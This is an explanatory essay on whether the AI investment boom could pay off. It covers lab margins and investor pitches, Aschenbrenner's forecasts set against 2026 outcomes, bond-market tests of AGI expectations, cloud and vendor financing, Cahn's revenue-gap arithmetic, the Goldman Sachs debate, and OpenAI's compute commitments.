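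The evidence that AI would be profitable was the weakest, and some evidence counted against it. Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was −94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, which means it spent $1.94 serving customers for every dollar of sales. The company expected margins of 50% in 2025 and as much as 77% by 2028. Higher sales might not bring profits quickly, because the next model costs more to train. When Anthropic later raised its revenue forecasts, it also delayed the date it expected to become cash-flow positive from 2027 to 2028, as Sri Muppidi of The Information reported.

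Rivals could also take the profit. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often match proprietary ones within a year. If so, a lab has about a year to earn back a model's cost before customers can get something similar for much less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told investors

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. That year, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that the company had no revenue and no idea how it would make any. He said the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. OpenAI has warned investors in writing that it may never make a profit, and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody knows what role money will play after AGI.

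Anyone who invested on those terms did so without establishing who would buy the product. Anthropic began in a similar position. Fortune quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that when the company started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money".

In 2023 TechCrunch obtained a fundraising deck in which Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces part of the report. Anthropic wanted to build a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the best AI at the time, and it estimated that this would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. Its revenue in 2023 was about $40 million.

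To make its case about returns, Anthropic claimed in the deck that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). The second claim addressed the problem of rivals. If a lead becomes permanent, a developer can lose money on several generations of models and recover it later, and an investor who waits for proof of revenue will miss the chance.

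It is too early to reject the prediction, but the evidence so far is against it. Early leads were evidently not permanent, since Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in 2023 and reported more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, even if different accounting explains part of the gap.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts and what happened by 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most widely read version of the argument, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He expected training compute to keep growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms to contribute as much again. He thought these gains, together with improvements that turn chatbots into agents, would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared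 to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student.

Aschenbrenner expected about 100,000 times more "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase would lower the model's loss by about 7%, if the formula holds that far. The formula predicts only the loss, so the comparison with schoolchildren was Aschenbrenner's own judgement about what such a drop would mean in practice.

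Aschenbrenner's financial forecasts are easier to check. He estimated that a big technology company would reach a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI by around mid-2026, extrapolating from OpenAI's run rate, which had been doubling about every six months. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation whose author had Claude do most of the analysis, calls this his clearest miss, because the best figure it found in March was $60 billion. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the essay's claims about electricity and benchmarks.

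| Forecast from June 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| One company reaches a $100 billion AI run rate by about mid-2026 | Anthropic was at about $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, on Sacra's estimates |
| The largest training clusters of 2026 cost tens of billions of dollars and use about a gigawatt | S&P Global describes a one-gigawatt centre, at $25–30 billion, as a baseline for training the next models |
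| The world invests about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Dubach guessed that $400–500 billion of planned capex at five large companies was specific to AI |
| Electricity becomes the main constraint | Lead times for large gas turbines reached six years, according to Dubach |
| Models soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions | The best score rose from about 60% to 94.3% |

Revenue reached the forecast level months later than predicted, which is a good result for an extrapolation that many readers thought absurd. The forecast was much less accurate for OpenAI, the company whose growth was extrapolated. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year.

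*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which is partly AI-written, gives a more mixed verdict. It grades three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. This matters to investors because open models limit what a leading lab can charge.

Aschenbrenner also got the order of events wrong. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that once one company reached $100 billion of AI revenue, big technology companies would each be willing to invest "many hundreds of billions" and one would probably sell bonds on a similar scale. The spending largely came before the revenue. Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast to $220 billion when no company was known to have reached that milestone.

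### The late-2024 slowdown and the reply from reasoning models

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own lab, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

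The scaling laws had always predicted small drops in loss for large increases in compute, so disappointment with Orion did not show that they had failed. A new model can match its predicted loss and still disappoint the people who use it. A shortage of text is a more serious problem. Under the scaling formula, a developer that kept Chinchilla's training data fixed and added only parameters could never get the loss below 1.892, which is only 4% below Chinchilla's own loss, no matter how much it spent.

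OpenAI already had another way to use compute. In September 2024 it had released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more computation on each question. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model.

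Reasoning models revived the case for buying compute, but they also changed how a lab's costs grow. A lab pays to train a model once and spreads that cost over all its customers, but it pays for thinking time on every question. More of its spending therefore rises with usage, since answering more questions requires running more chips. The lead in reasoning models was also short-lived, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a much cheaper one in January 2025.

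### Altman's argument for exponential investment

Altman's *Three Observations*, published a few weeks after DeepSeek's model came out, gives a brief argument for why a lab should keep spending more. He claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so equal gains in intelligence require exponentially more resources. But he also claimed that the social and economic value of each gain grows "super-exponentially", and concluded that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

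Altman's conclusion follows if his premises are true. Suppose each step multiplies cost by ten and value by v. If v is 20, value per dollar doubles at every step. If v is 5, total value still rises, but value per dollar halves at every step and investment eventually stops making sense. If value is super-exponential, v keeps growing and eventually passes ten. Altman gave no measurement of v, and v cannot be calculated from scaling laws because they contain no prices.

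Altman was also writing about value to society, which may not become revenue for OpenAI. He compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread through the whole economy, and wrote that "we don't think much about transistors, or transistor companies". If AI follows the same path, he could be right about its value even if investors in the labs earn only ordinary returns.

### How much belief in AGI an investment required

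An investor did not have to think AGI was likely to justify betting on it. OpenAI capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment, so a 1% chance of reaching the cap was enough to break even on average, ignoring the time it would take. Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion in early 2023. By May 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises 65 billion at record 965 billion valuation* (2026). That is 235 times the 2023 figure, though early investors gained less because new shares diluted their stakes. Even someone who thought Anthropic's pitch deck was probably wrong could reasonably have invested at the 2023 price.

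Conventional valuation models had no place for AGI at all. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, valued Nvidia in June 2023 by forecasting the future market for AI chips, Nvidia's share of it and its profit margins. He arrived at a figure well below the share price. Anthropic's own forecasts were also ordinary in form, if not in size. Muppidi reported that the company expected up to $18 billion of sales in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. (It booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.)

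The investment firm Coatue reportedly went further, forecasting that Anthropic would be valued at $2 trillion by 2030, according to Telugu Times' *Claude AI*, a secondhand account of a leaked presentation from January 2026. Even that valuation does not require AGI, because at 20 times earnings it implies $100 billion in annual profit, which Microsoft and Alphabet have each already earned in a year. But it could also reflect a one-in-five chance of $500 billion in annual profit from automating much of the economy and a four-in-five chance of no profit. It is impossible to tell from a valuation alone whether investors are confident in a very successful software company or see a modest chance of something much bigger.

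### What interest rates suggest

Bond prices offer a different test, because they depend on what people expect for the whole economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed it in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates. The standard formula is:

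r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%, while 30% growth gives 31%. Real rates in early 2023 were far below that, and the three economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or otherwise, within 30 years.

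This is strong evidence against widespread confidence in transformative AI, but weaker evidence against a belief that it might happen. If everyone were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% after ten years, a 30-year bond would yield about 22% a year. With a 50% chance of the jump it would yield about 5.3%, with a 10% chance about 3.35%, and with no chance 3%. A small chance has little effect on the yield because the bond's price is an average over both futures, so a 10% chance that the payment will be nearly worthless to a much richer owner lowers the price by only about 10%. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked American bonds did rise from roughly 1.5% at the start of 2023 to about 2.5% in early 2025, but government deficits and central bank policy could explain that without AI.

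Critics raised several other objections:

- Someone who expects human extinction has little use for the profits from betting on it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered that such a person could borrow and spend more now, or sell at a profit once other investors came to share the view.
- Most bond traders may simply not have thought about transformative AI. In that case, low rates show what the market believes without showing that it is right.
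- The gains might go to a small group of owners. Workers who fear losing their wages would then save more, which pushes rates down.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined how bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means that investors became less optimistic about growth, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, after seeing the new models. The sample of releases is small and other news arrived in the same weeks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that bond investors were steadily coming to expect AGI.

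Bond yields reflect the views of pension funds, central banks and millions of savers. To raise the $300 million it was seeking in early 2023, Anthropic needed only a few investors who disagreed with them.

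## 2023 and 2024: spending rises ahead of revenue, and the first dispute over the gap

Some of the investors who disagreed with the bond market also rented servers to the labs. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google committed more than $20 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the labs agreed to spend much of it on their investors' cloud services.

### What the cloud companies paid, and in what form

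Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest much more, $10 billion according to press reports. Its total had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

Amazon followed in September 2023 with an offer to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion. In return, Anthropic would move most of its software to AWS and train its models on Amazon's chips. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023) doubted that the deal would help AWS's finances much in the near term, but thought it showed that Amazon took Microsoft's lead in AI seriously. Amazon promised another $4 billion in November 2024. Google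 put about $550 million into Anthropic in early 2023 (one early report said almost $400 million) and agreed that October to add up to $2 billion.

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion since 2019 | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the second $4 billion |
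| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Microsoft provided part of its investment in OpenAI as cloud computing instead of cash, though the exact split is not public. The 2019 deal included so many credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that Azure earned hardly any revenue from OpenAI, according to internal data seen by The Information. In November 2023, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) cited unnamed people who said a significant portion of the $10 billion would also come as cloud computing. The Decoder later relayed a report that Microsoft's credits covered much of the cost of training OpenAI's models, while OpenAI paid mostly cash to run them for customers. Amazon, by contrast, invested its $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans it could swap for shares, according to *Anthropic,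 Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

Cloud credit costs an investor such as Microsoft less than its face value, because Microsoft has to supply the servers and electricity but gives up only the markup it would have charged. Cash that the lab spends on the investor's cloud has a similar effect. The FTC staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might help the cloud companies limit their potential losses. In internal documents, one of these companies ranked the chance to win a large cloud contract first among its reasons for investing. One also noted that if the lab could not pay, the cloud company could rent the servers to someone else or use them itself.

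A company with that fallback can afford to build for a customer with very little revenue. Amazon's first offer was about 100 times Anthropic's 2023 revenue. In April 2024, Amodei said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would rise to $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's sales for all of 2024 were less than half the cost of one of the models in training that April.

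The cloud companies could fund their AI spending from profits in their other businesses, and they hoped for much larger returns. OpenAI reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion, almost seven times what Microsoft had invested. Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic had grown more than ninefold on paper by April 2026, to about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026), based on what other investors had paid for Anthropic shares in February. That gain depends on what investors expect of Anthropic, so Amazon could profit from it even if its data centres never earned back their cost.

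### From Nvidia's sales to $600 billion

The build-out showed up first in Nvidia's accounts. The company makes most of the chips that train and run AI models. Its data-centre sales rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024, and reached $35.6 billion a year later. Cloud companies accounted for about half of the data-centre sales in the January 2024 quarter.

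In September 2023, Sequoia Capital investor David Cahn asked in *AI's $200B Question* who the final customers would be, and how much of the spending met existing demand and how much was in anticipation of future demand. Chips were scarce at the time, but the shortage was not enough to answer either question, because many of the startups waiting for chips were paying with venture capital.

He worked forward from Nvidia's sales of GPUs (graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip) to the revenue that would justify them:

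revenue needed = GPU sales ÷ GPUs' share of data-centre cost ÷ (1 − end user's gross margin)

Cahn expected Nvidia to be selling $50 billion of GPUs a year by the end of 2023. He assumed that GPUs were half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going to energy, buildings and backup generators, so $50 billion of GPUs meant $100 billion in total costs. He also assumed that the end users, such as startups selling AI products, would need a gross margin of 50%, so they would have to sell $200 billion of products to cover $100 billion of computing.

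He repeated the exercise in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. By then forecasts put Nvidia's data-centre sales at a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot, and the same two doublings gave $600 billion. (The forecast was good: Nvidia's sales in the quarter to January 2025 came to $142 billion at an annual rate.)

To find the gap, Cahn subtracted an estimate of AI revenue. In 2023 he counted $1 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies, for a total of $71 billion. That left a gap of a little over $125 billion. In 2024 he added a few more companies and calculated a gap of $500 billion. Almost all of the revenue was hypothetical, and he called the 2023 figures "dummy assumptions", chosen to be generous.

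The $600 billion figure is sensitive to both of his ratios. The table shows the revenue needed, in billions of dollars, for $150 billion of GPUs.

| GPUs' share of data-centre cost | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 536 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 429 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 357 | 500 | 833 |

Cahn had better support for the 50% cost share than for the 50% margin. Nvidia gave investors the same cost share in October 2023, but he assumed the margin. With no margin, the revenue required falls from $600 billion to $300 billion. The other $300 billion would cover the end users' salaries, marketing and profit, so a healthy software industry would need it, but it isn't needed to pay back the data centres.

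Other choices made his estimate too low. He left out the cloud company's profit, and a 30% gross margin would raise his estimate from $600 billion to $857 billion. He also counted only Nvidia's chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. On the other hand, Meta books part of what its GPUs earn as advertising revenue.

### Why one year's capex is the wrong yardstick

Cahn's gap is inconsistent because he subtracted a single year's revenue from $200 billion, which was the revenue that one year's chips would have to earn over their lifetime. Tom's Hardware reported the later $600 billion figure as the amount the industry had to earn every year. That would be correct only if companies bought the same quantity of chips every year for at least a full chip lifetime.

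Suppose chips generate revenue evenly over four years and then need replacing. Companies buy $50 billion of them in the first year and $150 billion in the second, and each dollar spent on chips requires four dollars of lifetime revenue, as Cahn assumed. The industry then needs $50 billion of revenue in the first year and $200 billion in the second. Cahn allowed for roughly $100 billion of revenue in 2024, which would leave a second-year gap of about $100 billion, a fifth of the gap he reported. But if companies kept buying $150 billion of chips every year, the industry would need $600 billion of revenue a year by the fifth year.

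Comparing a year's capex with that year's revenue has the same problem, because it counts the whole cost of a data centre against its first months of sales, or against no sales if the data centre is unfinished. The comparison can also be too lenient, because a company whose AI revenue equals its capex could still lose money if it spends most of that revenue on electricity and staff.

A better test uses annual figures on both sides:

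revenue ≥ depreciation + operating cost + cost of capital

The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders could get on other investments of similar risk. To apply the test, suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, half on sites that last 15 years and half on servers that last five. Its running costs are $7 billion a year and its cost of capital is 10%. The even split is based on Microsoft's statement in July 2024 that about half of its cloud and AI capex went on sites it expected to earn money for 15 years or more, and most of the rest on servers.

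| First-year cost | Calculation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 50 ÷ 15 + 50 ÷ 5 | 13.3 |
| Operating cost | assumed | 7.0 |
| Cost of capital | 10% of 100 | 10.0 |
| Revenue needed | | 30.3 |

The company needs about $30 billion of revenue in the first full year, less than a third of what it spent. By the fifth year it needs $25 billion, because it has written off part of the investment and must earn a return on less capital.

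The result depends heavily on how long the servers stay competitive. If the servers in the example last three years instead of five, the company needs $37 billion in the first year. Cahn thought investors were too optimistic about how long servers would stay competitive. Nvidia had announced a chip, the B100, with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing. Anyone renting out older chips might have to cut prices to match. He also expected competition to push prices down, since an hour of GPU time is much the same whoever sells it.

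AI revenue in 2023 was too low to meet even this easier test. On the five-year assumptions, the $100 billion of data-centre costs that Cahn inferred would have required roughly $30 billion of revenue a year, though this is imprecise because his figure includes energy. Reported AI revenue consisted mainly of OpenAI's $1 billion and the $10 billion that Microsoft *expected* to earn. By May 2026 Dubach had identified at least $63 billion of AI revenue, about twice the 2023 requirement. But he guessed that five companies were spending $400–500 billion on AI that year, which on the same assumptions would require another $120–150 billion of revenue annually.

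### The Goldman Sachs debate

Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024) in the same month as Cahn's second article. The report collected the views of two sceptics and three more optimistic analysts on whether roughly $1 trillion of planned investment would ever pay off.

Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the internet had been cheap even in its early days, when Amazon could undercut bookshops because it didn't have to pay for shops, whereas AI was expensive and companies were using it to replace low-wage work. His own team had found that AI could update its financial models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that AI's costs would fall as computing costs usually do, because competition had forced Intel to make chips cheaper and Nvidia had no serious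 rival.

Covello still expected the spending to continue. He thought big technology companies had no choice but to spend while the hype lasted, and could keep running experiments that lost money as long as corporate profits were high. He advised investors to hold shares in chipmakers, utilities and hyperscalers. His account combines two of the possible explanations for the boom: expectations, which he thought were mistaken, created the pressure to spend, and profits from other businesses paid for it.

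Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated AI's effect on the whole economy. About 20% of work was exposed to AI, and he thought companies could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving on labour costs at 27%. After adjusting for labour's share of production costs and for tasks that are hard to automate, he estimated that productivity would rise by 0.53% and GDP by about 0.9% over the decade.

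Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, used a similar method and estimated that AI would raise productivity by 9.2% and GDP by 6.1%. He assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks instead of 4.6%. He also counted output from displaced workers who found new jobs and from tasks that did not exist yet. These assumptions account for more than 80% of the difference in the productivity estimates.

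In an American economy of about $29 trillion, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of about $260 billion a year, and Briggs's implies nearly $1.8 trillion. With a gain of $260 billion, AI companies could hardly earn Cahn's $600 billion a year in the United States unless they took most of that revenue from wages or from other companies' sales. On Briggs's estimate, they could earn it and leave most of the benefit to their customers.

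Two Goldman technology analysts, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, defended the spending. Rangan expected infrastructure to come first and profitable applications last, as in earlier computing booms. Rich incumbents were leading this one, whereas many companies that overbuilt in the late 1990s had lacked the money and customers to sustain their spending. Sheridan thought comparing raw dollar amounts with past booms was misleading. Cloud companies were spending a little over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, and he considered the whole industry's spending, as a share of revenue, similar to that in earlier investment cycles.

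Both sides gave rough deadlines for useful AI applications to appear. Covello guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses had not become clearer within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. Sheridan said he could become more worried if no consumer applications reached large scale within 6 to 18 months.

### What happened to the 2024 expectations

Important uses appeared before Covello's deadline. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, much of it from businesses that used Claude to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organizations were spending at least $100,000 a year. Covello had named coding as one of the most promising uses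 in 2024, but he badly underestimated how much companies would pay for it.

Covello was right that the spending would continue, and his question about returns is still open. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, after paying for the computing it rented. That is good evidence that a lab can charge more than its running costs, but it does not show whether the owners of the servers are earning their cost of capital. Investors had begun to worry about this by October 2026, when news of Anthropic's slowing growth added to a fall in technology shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Enthusiasm was fading as Covello had described, but almost a year later than he had guessed and after uses for AI had emerged.

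OpenAI probably met Sheridan's condition with ChatGPT, which is largely a consumer product. Leaked payments to Microsoft imply that OpenAI's revenue was at least $0.55 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.06 billion in the third quarter of 2025. According to The Decoder's report on the same leak, running OpenAI's models cost $3.77 billion in 2024, compared with revenue of at least $2.47 billion. Actual revenue may have been much higher than these minimums. A separate leak implies about $3.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, nearly twice the minimum. Even so, the application Sheridan was waiting for may have arrived without covering its running costs.

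Sheridan's argument about ratios has held up less well. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's capex, net of asset sales and incentives, was $210.7 billion, more than its cloud business's annual revenue run rate of $184 billion. This ratio differs from his because Amazon's capex also covers warehouses and satellites. But even if those other businesses had accounted for all $65.0 billion of capex in the year to September 2024, and for the same amount two years later, the remaining $146 billion would be 79% of the cloud run rate.

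Rangan was right about who would lead the boom, and coding agents are arguably the "killer application" he was waiting for. But the possible loss he described, "tens of billions of dollars" of capex and interest income, now looks small. So does the $1 trillion of spending that Goldman expected over several years, since four companies are on course to spend about $740 billion in 2026 alone.

Data from 2026 cannot settle either economist's forecast. Acemoglu's estimate runs to 2034, and fast growth at a few AI companies is compatible with a small effect on the whole economy. Briggs expected adoption to remain too low over the next few years to produce large economy-wide gains, so weak productivity figures in 2026 would be little evidence against his forecast.

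## 2025: contracts and supplier financing that rest on future revenue

After cloud companies promised the labs billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI promised its suppliers hundreds of billions in 2025, mostly to be paid in years when it expected to be many times larger.

### Stargate and the DeepSeek shock

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Construction had started in Texas, but the partners were still choosing other sites and finalizing agreements.

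OpenAI's revenue run rate was then roughly $6 billion, according to figures from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in Fortune (2026). The planned investment in Stargate was about 80 times as large. The partners justified it by citing jobs, national security and progress towards AGI, and did not mention sales. Goldman (2025) said the project was meant to power an expected surge in AI use, and called it arguably the technology industry's biggest gamble ever.

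Six days after the announcement, investors sold AI shares heavily. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had said it spent only about $6 million on computing to train its model, and its free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* reported that the $593 billion loss in market value was more than double the previous one-day record for any company.

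That loss was over four times Nvidia's annual rate of data-centre sales. Investors must have lowered their expectations of how many chips companies would buy in later years, because DeepSeek's release had not changed what Nvidia had already earned.

The hyperscalers reached the opposite conclusion. Within days, Microsoft defended its plan to spend $80 billion on AI in its financial year and Meta defended spending up to $65 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). Alphabet then announced $75 billion of capex, almost 30% more than the market expected, according to UBS's *CIO maintains a positive view on the investment case*. Amazon announced more than $100 billion. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) put the four companies' combined capex at $151 billion in 2023 and $246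 billion in 2024, and forecast more than $320 billion for 2025. They spent about $380 billion that year.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that demand would grow exponentially as AI became more efficient. Amazon's Andy Jassy made a similar case (Buntz, 2025, *Amazon doubles down on AI, spending $100B+ in 2025*). They would be right only if usage grew faster than prices fell. Neither executive could know in early 2025 whether it would, so their plans relied on a forecast.

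They could also point to current demand. Nadella said that a shortage of capacity was already limiting Microsoft's AI sales. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected capex to grow more slowly in the financial year starting that July, but spending in the quarter to December 2025 was two-thirds higher than a year earlier. "I thought we were going to catch up," she told analysts in October, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge*. "We are not." Customers had evidently ordered more than Microsoft had planned for, but one of them was OpenAI, whose orders depended on its own forecasts.

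### OpenAI's commitments and its revenue

In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). OpenAI's revenue that year was reportedly $13 billion. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company of that size could make such commitments, Altman answered that revenue was well above $13 billion (Ma, 2025). The $20 billion annualized run rate he expected by the end of the year was a seventieth of the eight-year total.

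Altman justified the commitments by saying that revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI later gave investors a forecast of more than $280 billion for that year. Fortune (2025) reported that the commitments also included almost $100 billion for backup data-centre capacity to cover unforeseen demand from future products. Past sales could not have justified the backup capacity because those products did not yet exist.

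The $1.4 trillion was for computing deals with cloud and chip companies, and not all of it was binding. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz added up OpenAI's announced deals by supplier and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. His list includes $300 billion for Oracle, $38 billion for AWS and about $90 billion for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. Such totals can count the same capacity twice, because a data centre that OpenAI rents from a cloud company may contain chips from a separate OpenAI deal.

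Later figures were lower, but they measure different things. The July figure comes from an investor presentation described in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The November figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) by AIStockWire, a small tracker of compute contracts. The last is a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI.

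| Date | OpenAI's compute, in billions of dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 1,400 | Commitments over eight years, according to Altman |
| February 2026 | about 600 | Spending target given to investors |
| July 2026 | 856 | Projected compute bill in an investor presentation |
| November 2026 | 730 | Signed contracts, including optional amounts |
| Early December 2026 | about 750 | Compute bill to the end of the decade |

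Much of the apparent cut may come from the shorter period. Altman's $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year. If the July plan covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion. The February target would average $120 billion.

Compute alone would take roughly all of OpenAI's forecast revenue. The company expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If revenue then grew at a steady rate to $280 billion in 2030, the five-year total would be about $770 billion, compared with $750–856 billion for compute. The July presentation accordingly projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion of cash.

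The forecast was already in some doubt by the end of 2026. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion in November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of the *Journal*'s report.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

Some suppliers helped OpenAI pay for their products through vendor financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees some of its income.

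The largest proposed deal was a letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Fortune (2025). The plan had four steps:

1. OpenAI and its partners install a gigawatt of Nvidia systems.
2. Nvidia invests another instalment in OpenAI. Spread evenly, $100 billion comes to $10 billion per gigawatt.
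3. OpenAI puts the money towards more data centres and power.
4. The new data centres need more Nvidia chips, and the cycle repeats.

S&P Global estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $25–30 billion, so Nvidia's money would have covered between a third and two-fifths of that cost. OpenAI would have needed the rest from customers, lenders or other investors. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could stop investing, but its existing stake in OpenAI would lose value at the same time as its chip sales fell.

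The companies never completed the deal. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said they still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Talks then stalled after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the pledge was "never a commitment" but that Nvidia would still invest (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, 2026).

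By late February 2026 Nvidia was close to buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, according to an unverified *Financial Times* report relayed in Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026). The smaller deal would limit how much Nvidia could lose, but it would also remove a safeguard, because under the original plan Nvidia would have paid only as OpenAI built.

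The letter was not binding, but its announcement helped push Nvidia's market value above $5 trillion within weeks, according to Longport's *Rumors come true?*. Investors had priced in sales that neither company had contracted for.

### AMD's warrants and Nvidia's guarantee to CoreWeave

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD processors. In return, AMD issued OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each, according to AMD's regulatory filing. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI buys more chips and AMD's share price rises. The last batch requires a share price of $600.

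OpenAI pays cash for the chips, and the warrants it receives as an incentive leave AMD's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If AMD's shares reached $600, the full set of warrants would be worth $96 billion, slightly more than Tunguz's $90 billion estimate for the chips. OpenAI would in effect get the chips for free, paid for by investors who were optimistic about AMD partly because OpenAI was buying from it.

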